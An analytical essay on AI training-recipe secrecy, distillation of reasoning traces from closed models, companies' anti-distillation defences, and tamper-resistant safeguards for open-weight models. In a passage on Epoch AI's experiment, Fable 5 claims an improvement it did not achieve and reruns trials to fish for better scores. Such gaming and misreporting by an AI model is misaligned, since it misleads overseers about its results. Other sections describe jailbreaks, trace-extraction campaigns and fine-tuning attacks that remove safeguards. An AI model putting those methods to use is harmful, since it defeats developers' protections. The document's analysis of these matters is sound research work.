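The argument that withholding a recipe is worth little has three premises: other teams soon rediscover it, people who train small models need little reinforcement learning anyway, and employees who know the recipe change jobs.

DeepSeek and Moonshot described similar reinforcement learning on the same day, which supports the first premise. Later results are weaker evidence for it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's work, reports that several groups reached comparable performance with open data, although DeepSeek had not released all the details of its method. But those groups knew the outline of the method, so their results show that an outline is often enough, not that outsiders would have found the method unaided.

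Even with the outline, small teams often failed at the reinforcement learning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight distilled model. One group had reported gains of 10–15% on contest mathematics, but the retest found no significant improvement. Two others improved on the 2024 AIME, but their gains did not carry over to the 2025 one. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests.

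The premise about small models is true when a good teacher model is available. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The 26-minute s1 fine-tune brought the instruction-tuned version to 50.0%, and distillation from R1 brought the base model to 72.6%. A follower with a small model therefore has little use for a secret reinforcement-learning recipe, though whoever makes the teacher still needs such a recipe.

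The recipe still matters when training uses little reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues note that many academic teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and reported AIME scores well below 20%, including one much-discussed method that reached 6.87%. Xu and colleagues' own recipe took the same model to 80.3%. It used 3,900 GPU-hours, close to the 3,800 that the Berkeley team used on slower chips to train DeepScaleR, which scored 43.1%. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the choice of data and training stages probably matters a lot.

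There is little evidence about how much departing staff spread recipes. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* marks five people as having left, none of them among the 18 core contributors, and doesn't show where they went. People who leave can remember an algorithm, the order of training stages and which approaches failed, but they can't lawfully take the datasets or the code and would struggle to rebuild either from memory.

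Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues more broadly that AI companies have little "secret sauce". Its main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But some of these developers train on the outputs of closed models, so the gap may be small because they copied the results of a secret recipe without learning the recipe.

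### How hard recipes are to reinvent

Two recent findings about the frontier seem to conflict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in their performance came from training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of the differences at the frontier. Companies' own efficiency advantages mattered more among weaker models than at the frontier. Kaplan, by contrast, says better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability.

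Both can be right, because Kaplan is describing growth over time, while the release-date term in the regression absorbs any improvement that all developers shared. If most new methods reach every leading company within months, algorithms could drive progress without giving any company much of an advantage, and secrecy would protect little. But the regression also depends on compute figures that companies rarely publish. If outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute, as Kaplan says, the regression would wrongly attribute gains from Anthropic's methods to compute.

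*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI models could reinvent Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The experiment used two models whose training data predated the method's publication. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and was asked to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

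OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 found no improvement, though it claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score. In its own working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

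Newer models that were probably trained on the paper still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. These results suggest that much of a recipe's value lies in the settings and small decisions that papers leave out.

This evidence covers one method and one kind of task, and it comes from AI agents rather than human research teams. The agents also had a harder job than DeepSeek because nobody had told them which general approach would succeed. Their failure is therefore better evidence about methods that companies never announce than about methods like o1's.

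The results may also date quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the same Sol model post-trained another model from a loosely worded prompt. Inside OpenAI it presumably had the company's code, data and environments, which an outside team would lack. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If rivals sped up equally, a secret that would have lasted six months would last three. But the leader would gain as much ability in those three months as it once did in six, so its lead would be just as large.

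### What leading companies spend

The value of a secret recipe also depends on the size of the runs it improves. The published costs are small. At $2 per GPU-hour, Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra cost $280,000. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $535,000 on post-training its M1 model.

R1's GPU-hours already suggested that Epoch AI's estimate of its reinforcement learning was too high, and the token count confirms it. Epoch assumed some 2 trillion tokens, but even if every attempt had run to its length limit, R1-Zero would have written at most

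8,200 × 512 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 512 × 65,536 ≈ 2.1 × 10^11 tokens,

about a tenth of the estimate. At the same eight operations per active weight for each token, the run used under 2% of the compute that went into pretraining V3.

Leading companies were planning far larger runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise spending on reinforcement learning to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. OpenAI's o3 had already used ten times as much training compute as o1, and Epoch AI thinks that figure covers only reasoning training.

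Kaplan said that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. Renting that much compute costs about $200 million, which is a rough ceiling on the cost of reinforcement learning for each of those models. The largest models may have cost more, and the ceiling leaves out experiments.

It also leaves out spending on environments, which no leading company publishes. DeepSeek's work shows why environments are expensive. It collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had an earlier model write programs that generated new tests. It kept only the tests that correct solutions passed and that caught faulty ones. For real software projects, each check took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved only modestly there. Training agents on long tasks requires solving that problem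 many times.

### The case for publishing and the case for restraint

Outside researchers can study the risks of a training method only if they know what it is. For example, DeepSeek reported that when it rewarded R1 for high scores from a preference model for too long, the reward kept rising while R1 got worse at programming, so other developers can watch for the same fault. Redwood Research thinks outsiders can already learn much of what they need to know about reinforcement learning from open-weight models. That makes publishing more recipes less urgent, but it supports having some published.

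Publishing also lets others catch weak claims. The retest of small reasoning models, which overturned a reported gain, was possible because their makers had released them. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked o1's training curve in the same way.

Xu and colleagues say that a handful of companies with huge computing resources have come to dominate research, leaving out universities and smaller firms with plenty of talent. They argue that cheap methods anyone can use would let more people contribute. Their employer, Sina Weibo, is one of the firms that would benefit.

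On the other side, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's traces. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series about the race to superhuman AI, makes a national-security argument for secrecy. It accuses American companies of practically handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, and compares them with the physicists who debated before the Second World War whether to publish their work on nuclear fission. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to continue the research but keep the results from the Nazis.

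The comparison is weaker than it looks. Those physicists wanted to hide the discovery itself, that splitting an atom releases neutrons that can split others. A company that sells a reasoning model reveals the equivalent fact, that such a model can be built, because it has to show customers that the model works. The physicists' policy is more like keeping secret a method that a company uses internally and never mentions.

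DeepSeek published its recipe and model weights despite acknowledging that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable and that users could remove a public model's protections with further training. Both safety concerns apply more directly to the weights than to the recipe.

### Which recipes to withhold

Once a company has announced what its general method can do, keeping the method secret does little to keep the company ahead. OpenAI gained a few months at most from secrecy, and stayed ahead mainly because it had o3 ready before R1 appeared. Settings and efficiency improvements for the largest runs are more worth hiding. A 20% saving is worth $40 million on a $200 million run, but about $3 on the s1 run. Small teams therefore lose little if companies keep such improvements secret, and the companies can earn money from them until rivals catch up, perhaps for one generation of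 models.

Keeping general methods secret is a poor way to slow the dangerous spread of reasoning ability. Suppose six groups could each rediscover a recipe within a year, and each would independently publish it with probability one third. The chance that it stays secret is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. If only three groups could rediscover it, the chance is still only about 30%.

Environments, verifiers and datasets for dangerous skills are the parts most worth withholding, and a developer could reasonably keep them private indefinitely. They take expert work to build, and as R1's third stage showed, good training data can transfer an ability without the rest of the recipe. A government evaluator can examine them in private to check a company's claims, so outsiders don't need general access. Secrecy offers less protection against hacking, because anyone can build tasks from public software with known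 flaws and use a program to check whether an attack worked. In biology, checking whether something works may require a laboratory, so a working verifier would be much harder to replace.

Developers should publish findings about how training goes wrong immediately, because these give rivals little commercial advantage and every developer who repeats a mistake adds to the risk.

For anything in between, a developer could adapt Epoch's test before deciding. It could give outside researchers or current AI models only the announcement it plans to make and a fixed number of GPU-hours, then measure how much of the gain they recover. If they recover most of it, hiding the method hinders outside research and protects almost nothing. If they recover 15%, secrecy is delaying replication, and the developer should repeat the test every few months because newer models may do better.

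## Hiding reasoning traces from would-be copiers

Even if a company keeps its training method secret, others can reproduce much of the result by training on text the finished model writes. DeepSeek trained on its own models' output when it built R1. s1 trained on traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking without knowing how Google had trained that model, and got a better student by switching to R1's traces. Teacher-free methods such as ReasonMaxxer cost as little but scored far lower on the AIME.

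For a group without a large budget, access to a teacher model's reasoning traces can replace knowing how to train such a model. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from the start. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that people who use GPT, Claude and Gemini models through an API now get a summary of the reasoning along with the final answer.

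Companies call unauthorised copying of this kind adversarial distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body of leading developers, gives the clearest definition. Distillation is authorised when a company copies its own model or when an open model's licence permits it, and adversarial when someone gains covert access to the teacher model, often in breach of its terms of use. The training step is the same in both cases. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, uses the term only for copying that benefits a foreign adversary. A university team that broke a provider's terms would probably meet the Forum's definition but not CNAS's.

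### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

Supervised fine-tuning corrects the student at every token. The s1 traces averaged 4,700 tokens, so each one gave the student thousands of small corrections, including at the points where the teacher noticed a mistake or dropped an approach. A bare AIME answer carries at most log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits, and a student trained to write it straight after the question is practising guessing. Even training on short worked solutions can do harm, as it did to LIMO's starting model.

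Even without traces, a strong model's answers are useful as an answer key for RL, since they can cover questions that no textbook answers. Traces help more when a student model is too weak to earn rewards in RL, because training on them can teach it to solve some problems first.

A strong model can also grade a weaker model's work. CNAS points out that checking "1 + 2 = 3" takes little ability, whereas telling whether a whole codebase has been converted to another language without breaking anything takes a very capable judge. Hiding reasoning traces doesn't prevent this use, because the grade is in the model's answer, which users still see.

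A summary of a reasoning trace typically names the ideas that worked and the main intermediate results but omits the derivations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that student models perform better when trained on full traces than on summaries. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, students that Anthropic trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while students trained on summaries of those traces scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a similar comparison by OpenAI on coding and defensive security tasks, in which students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on summaries, even after light RL.

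The Anthropic gap of 8.6 points matters commercially to a company selling a coding model, but the 71.8% reached with summaries is still a high score, only a few points below that of the open-weight GLM-5.2 in CAISI's test. How much a student learns from summaries depends on what it could do beforehand. If it started at 70%, it learned almost nothing from them, but if it started at 50%, it learned most of what it would have from the full traces.

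### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

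| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after | Rough volume in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, censorship-safe versions of political questions | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding and tool use | 120–325 billion |

The last column is a rough estimate. Nathan Lambert of Ai2, whom CNAS cites, put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The column is calculated as if exchanges were about the same length for all three companies. MiniMax's coding sessions were probably longer than average, so DeepSeek's share was probably even smaller than estimated.

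An equal three-way split of the total would give each company 8 to 21 times as much text as R1's entire fine-tuning set, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS overstates the gap when it writes that even a third of the total would exceed that set by orders of magnitude. But the split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share comes out smaller than the R1 set. That share is still at least 300 times as much text as s1 trained on, although some of it was grading and political rewording, which wouldn't teach a student model to reason.

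Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

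OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It had noticed low-level activity at the start of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity peaked on 24 and 25 July at 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it shut the operation down. The operators obtained reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, but did not break its encryption or reach stored user conversations. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link, and told the news site CyberScoop that it was withholding details for security reasons.

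Sixteen thousand prompts is tiny compared with the February figures, but if each had yielded one usable trace, the prompts from those two days would have produced enough traces for sixteen training sets the size of s1's.

Both companies have an interest in these accounts because they sell products that compete with cheap Chinese models. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Some of the reception was mocking. The headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ends with "How the turn tables", a joke about a company whose own models learned from other people's writing.

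The companies' motive to exaggerate doesn't mean they invented the campaigns. Three companies (Google is the third) have reported similar activity, and naming a rival's staff on weak evidence would be a strange risk. Their motive is a stronger reason to doubt their claims about how much the copying helped than their claims that it happened.

### Whether copying explains strong Chinese models

DeepSeek first faced the charge in early 2025, after it released R1. Javaheri and colleagues write that the allegations drew a rebuttal later that year and then resurfaced. DeepSeek based its answer partly on its experiment with a Qwen model older than o1. That is a fair reply about R1's method, but it doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic reported in 2026. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but its article includes no answer from the company.

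CNAS wants the government to act against distillation, but it also gives the best reasons to doubt that anyone knows how large the effect is. To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this if coding is easier to copy, but so could a decision to use scarce compute on skills that customers pay for. CNAS says the two explanations can't be told apart without the companies' internal data.

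It nonetheless infers a large effect from the companies' behaviour. It argues that the campaigns took effort and the companies are competent, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if copying weren't worthwhile. The prices make this a weak inference. At $5 per million tokens, the upper end of the rates used earlier, all the tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost $750,000 to $2 million, shared among three companies, though resellers may have charged more or less. A company would pay its share of that for data it expected to be only moderately useful.

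CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University who has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that copying was common. China's market for expert-written data and RL environments is smaller than America's, which would give Chinese developers a reason to get such data elsewhere.

Javaheri and colleagues trained models from several families on the same mathematics questions, either by distillation or by RL. RL alone gave higher accuracy than distillation alone in all cases but one, so a company that only copied would fall short of one that could do RL well. Distillation followed by RL gave the highest accuracy. Distillation mostly raised the share of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and RL then made it solve them reliably in one. That matches what Yue and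 colleagues found with R1's distilled models, and it means that a competent developer gains more from a teacher's traces than an incompetent one does. Most likely, copying sped up some Chinese developers who were already good, though nobody outside those companies can say by how many months. The effect was probably largest in coding agents, the main target of the two largest campaigns.

### How well the defences work

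In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this figure counts reasoning tokens. 许 adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paying traffic. Anthropic's post also accused a fourth company, Zhipu (developer of the GLM models, known abroad as Z.ai), of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

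The percentage can only cover extraction that Anthropic detects, so it would exclude a distiller who escaped notice or moved to another company's model. Anthropic calls the evidence early.

The effect of a cut that size depends on how much data the copier needs. A hundredfold cut to the 800,000 examples in R1's third training stage would leave 8,000, probably too few for that stage but eight times as many as the s1 team used. Cutting the volume therefore hampers a company trying to teach its model new abilities on a large scale much more than it hampers someone trying to elicit abilities that a good base model already has.

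OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an AI-written news brief, reports that in the same test, which used six attacking models, the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

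At a success rate of 0.9%, copiers need about 111 attempts per trace, where they used to need four or five. Collecting 1,000 traces would take some 111,000 attempts instead of about 4,400. That makes copying much more expensive and, more usefully, easier to notice, since OpenAI reportedly bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. Copying is still possible, though. The test also covers only attacks that OpenAI thought to include, and the company said the method behind the July campaign was new to it.

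Javaheri and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if no hidden trace leaks. Earlier studies of these defences, including Anthropic's, tested the student model right after distillation. A serious copier would then train the student with RL, and a defence that looks effective before RL can fail after it.

They tested this on antidistillation sampling, a defence in which the teacher's developer alters its outputs so that they make poor training material. The defence also cut the teacher's own accuracy, by 10%, 30% and 86% at the three strengths tested. Students trained on the altered text did worse than a normal student at first. After RL, the students from the two weaker settings had nearly caught up, and they beat a student trained with RL alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the students, and it did so by making the teacher very bad. Even a 10% loss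 would probably be more than a company could accept in a product.

Showing only summaries of the traces was no more effective at preventing copying. One version of a 3-billion-parameter student model was trained on a larger open model's full traces, and another on data based only on summaries and final answers. The version trained on full traces scored higher after distillation, but after RL the two scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar with two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, as teachers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw the findings before publication and agreed to their release.

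This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, where full traces kept their advantage after light RL, but differences between the two tests could explain it. OpenAI used coding and security tasks, while the Oxford-led team used mathematics, where a summary may preserve more of what matters because a few key steps largely determine the rest. OpenAI's RL was also "lightweight", and more of it might have closed the gap. If Anthropic's 80.4% and 71.8% come from students tested straight after distillation, as in its earlier work, RL might shrink that gap too. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources for RL on students above 3 billion parameters and did not try to copy any company's best model. A student that small can learn a lot from even a partial account of a solution. It is unknown whether summaries would work as well for a model near the frontier, but a developer with large students and a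 few thousand GPU-hours could find out.

If the result holds at scale, a company can protect its reasoning only by giving less information to everyone, including researchers who want every step of a proof. Javaheri and colleagues think defences should instead look for patterns across many requests, because no single request shows whether it comes from a researcher or a copier. The available reports suggest that such methods mostly detect copying campaigns only after they have happened, and copiers who spread their requests over many accounts are hard to spot in time.

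None of these defences affects the cheapest kind of copying. Anyone can download R1 or a newer open-weight model and read its full traces, so a hobbyist with $20 loses nothing when OpenAI hides its reasoning, unless the hobbyist needs a skill that only closed models have. Hiding traces protects the lead of the best closed teacher over the best open one, which is largest on long tasks with tools. That lead shrinks whenever a well-funded copier succeeds and publishes the resulting weights, since everyone else can then learn from that model without an account. Anthropic urges other developers to adopt similar defences because copiers can move to the least protected strong model.

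### Washington and Beijing

The American government has taken the companies' side. According to CNAS, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found in a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American frontier models. The memorandum outlined plans to help American companies and hold the foreign entities accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish such campaigns.

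In September the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, which carries no penalties, on distillation campaigns by China-based AI companies. Javaheri and colleagues cite it as evidence that copiers also target smaller closed models, including those in their own experiments. China's government responded to the growing pressure by threatening "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

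Punishing a foreign company requires evidence that a government is willing to show, and OpenAI has declined to show its own. Better detection at home may be more achievable. According to CNAS, the information needed to detect copying is scattered across companies. Many customers reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with Anthropic. If a copier uses several such services, each sees only part of the activity, and privacy law and contracts limit how much the companies can share. Letting them share account and payment signals, but not the content of conversations, would address that problem directly. It would also give a handful of competitors a shared blacklist, so wrongly accused customers would need a way to appeal.

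### What users and auditors lose

Most of the people affected by these measures aren't copying anything. In a notice to developers, Anthropic says that new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning on several recent models, and that on its latest ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. The company concedes that such edits have legitimate uses, and some developers have had to change their software. According to 许, the classifier that blocks extraction attempts wrongly stops fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, so a developer whose agents send a million requests a month could pay for up to a thousand that were wrongly stopped. Users can also get lower-quality answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's explanation that when Fable's classifiers flag a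 request as distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user is told.

O'Shei's complaint concerns safety. Users pay for the reasoning tokens, and when an agent works alone for hours, a fault often shows first in its reasoning. If users can't read the reasoning, they take longer to notice that an agent has stopped following instructions, and perhaps don't notice until it has deleted something. Summaries help, but they drop detail, which may include the one odd sentence that matters. By reading what Fable 5 wrote as it worked, Epoch AI's researchers learned why it had kept repeating its failed experiments.

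Auditors have another reason to want the raw text. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for training that several times put pressure on the reasoning traces (the chain of thought, or CoT). Such pressure can make a trace look better than the behaviour behind it, so that people mistake deliberate misconduct for an honest error. Outsiders who see only summaries are unlikely to notice this change and must rely on the company to report it.

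OpenAI made an argument for hiding traces when it released o1. A company that shows traces to customers has a reason to train them to be polite and presentable, which can make them less reliable as evidence of the model's reasoning. If customers never see the traces, the company can leave them untrained and monitor them. This is a reason to hide traces from the public, but not from an auditor.

Javaheri and colleagues' finding sharpens the conflict, because a summary detailed enough to reveal what went wrong may also be detailed enough to train on. But someone investigating a failed agent needs the full trace of one run, while a copier needs at least about a thousand traces on well-chosen problems. A company could therefore let customers unlock a few complete traces after an incident, and let vetted auditors read as many as they like on its own computers, where they can't take copies away.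 A copier with thousands of accounts could still collect a thousand unlocked traces, so the allowance would have to depend on verified identity. Government evaluators are easier to accommodate, since they already work under confidentiality agreements and have no model to train.

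## Whether capability limits must be built into the base model

Hiding recipes and traces has no effect on weights that a developer has already published. Anyone can download them and train them further, and the s1 run suggests that the training can cost about $20. This led to the third conclusion of early 2025, that a developer who wants to keep a dangerous ability from the public has to keep it out of the base model.

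1. Post-training mostly brings out what the base model already supports.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can redo the post-training cheaply.
3. A limit that the developer adds only in post-training therefore binds only people who leave the weights alone.
4. A limit meant to bind everyone else has to be in the base model before release.

The first step holds for short RL runs, which mostly bring out existing ability, but large-scale distillation can add new ability. This weakens the fourth step, because if outsiders can teach a model what its pretraining left out, a limit in the base model isn't permanent either. The limit lasts only while that training costs more than anyone will pay. The argument therefore depends on how much more it costs to add an ability than to bring out an existing one.

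The second step holds less well for very large models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and far more to train. Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI expect mainly well-resourced groups to modify models of that size, according to their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). But they also point out that such a group can publish its modified copy for everyone else to download.

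### Declining, being unable and being out of reach

A model declines a request when post-training has taught it to refuse, though the knowledge and skill are still in its weights. A model is unable when its weights don't support the task, so a user who gets past every refusal still receives nothing useful. Inability is a matter of degree, as it was for contest problems, and a claim of inability means little without a stated number of attempts and amount of further training. A model is out of reach when its developer keeps the weights private, regardless of what others could do with the model if they had them.

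Modest further training removes an open-weight model's refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, relays the view that safety fine-tuning often leaves a model's abilities in place and acts as a "wrapper" around them. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens refusals too, so a company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions may loosen its safeguards without noticing.

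Refusals are much more useful on a closed model, because customers can only send it text. Customers can still try jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its refusals. Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that jailbreaks found with few resources defeat even the extra classifiers companies add. But every attempt passes through the company's computers, and the company can correct the model for all its customers at once, which it couldn't do if they had downloaded copies.

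Keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect its refusals. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through their interface, which can override the refusals. And anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model as freely as an open one.

### Training a model to resist further training

Some researchers have tried to make post-training limits last. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first trained a model to respond to text on a hazardous subject as if the text were noise. Then they repeated the following cycle 750 times.

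1. Fine-tune copies of the model briefly on the hazardous subject, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copies predict hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the attacked copies would do worse, while keeping performance on ordinary text close to what it was.

With θ for the weights, the training minimises

λ₁ × L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ).

L₁ is small when an attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text are close to random, and L₂ is small when the model still handles ordinary text well. The two λ values set the weight of each term.

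Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. They used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark that tests expert knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model that guesses at random gets 25% on average. The table shows scores as percentages, with post-attack scores averaged over all the attacks.

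| Subject | No defence | Best earlier defence, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The attacks removed almost all of the earlier defences' effect, while TAR kept scores close to guessing. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by about ten points.

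An average over attacks is the wrong measure of security, though, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the published attacks on the biosecurity model five times each, with the training examples in a new random order each time. For all three attacks, the best of the five runs brought the score back above 60%, although Tamirisa and colleagues had reported two of them as complete failures. Small changes to the training settings then made the attacks succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues also tested a second defence, RepNoise, which failed in much the same way.

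They also found that the defence had caused damage the general-knowledge test missed. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had fallen from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Much of the hazardous knowledge was still recoverable.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't imply that the safe would last an hour. *TamperTest*, a newer framework for testing these defences, moves in that direction. It tracks a model's behaviour throughout an attack and combines the results into one score, so a defence that only delays an attacker is credited only for the delay.

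*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals, and proposes training the model to give flawed answers to hazardous requests once that happens. Across eight models trained this way, 51–90% of the answers contained an error that a judge considered fatal, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. Someone who can't check the answers might waste months on them. But sampling many times helps an attacker, just as it helps a model on a mathematics contest. When the researchers drew 64 answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and looked for agreement among them, they recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts, and the rate was considerably higher for some of the other models. The evaluation also leaves out attackers who have their own source of correct information.

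### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can avoid teaching a model hazardous knowledge by removing documents that contain it from the pretraining data. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological threats.

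The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to drop. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s.

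O'Brien and colleagues erred on the side of removing too much. For their strictest model, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with enough blocked terms, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered one on the biological questions but did about as well on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The filtered models still resisted, and did so more than ten times better than the post-training defences used for comparison. The s1 run nearly doubled its model's AIME score with about 24 million tokens, counting repeats. This attack used thirteen times as many tokens and did not give the filtered models the missing biology. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is what one would expect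 if s1's training brought out existing ability and this attack had to teach something new. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the post-training defences but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

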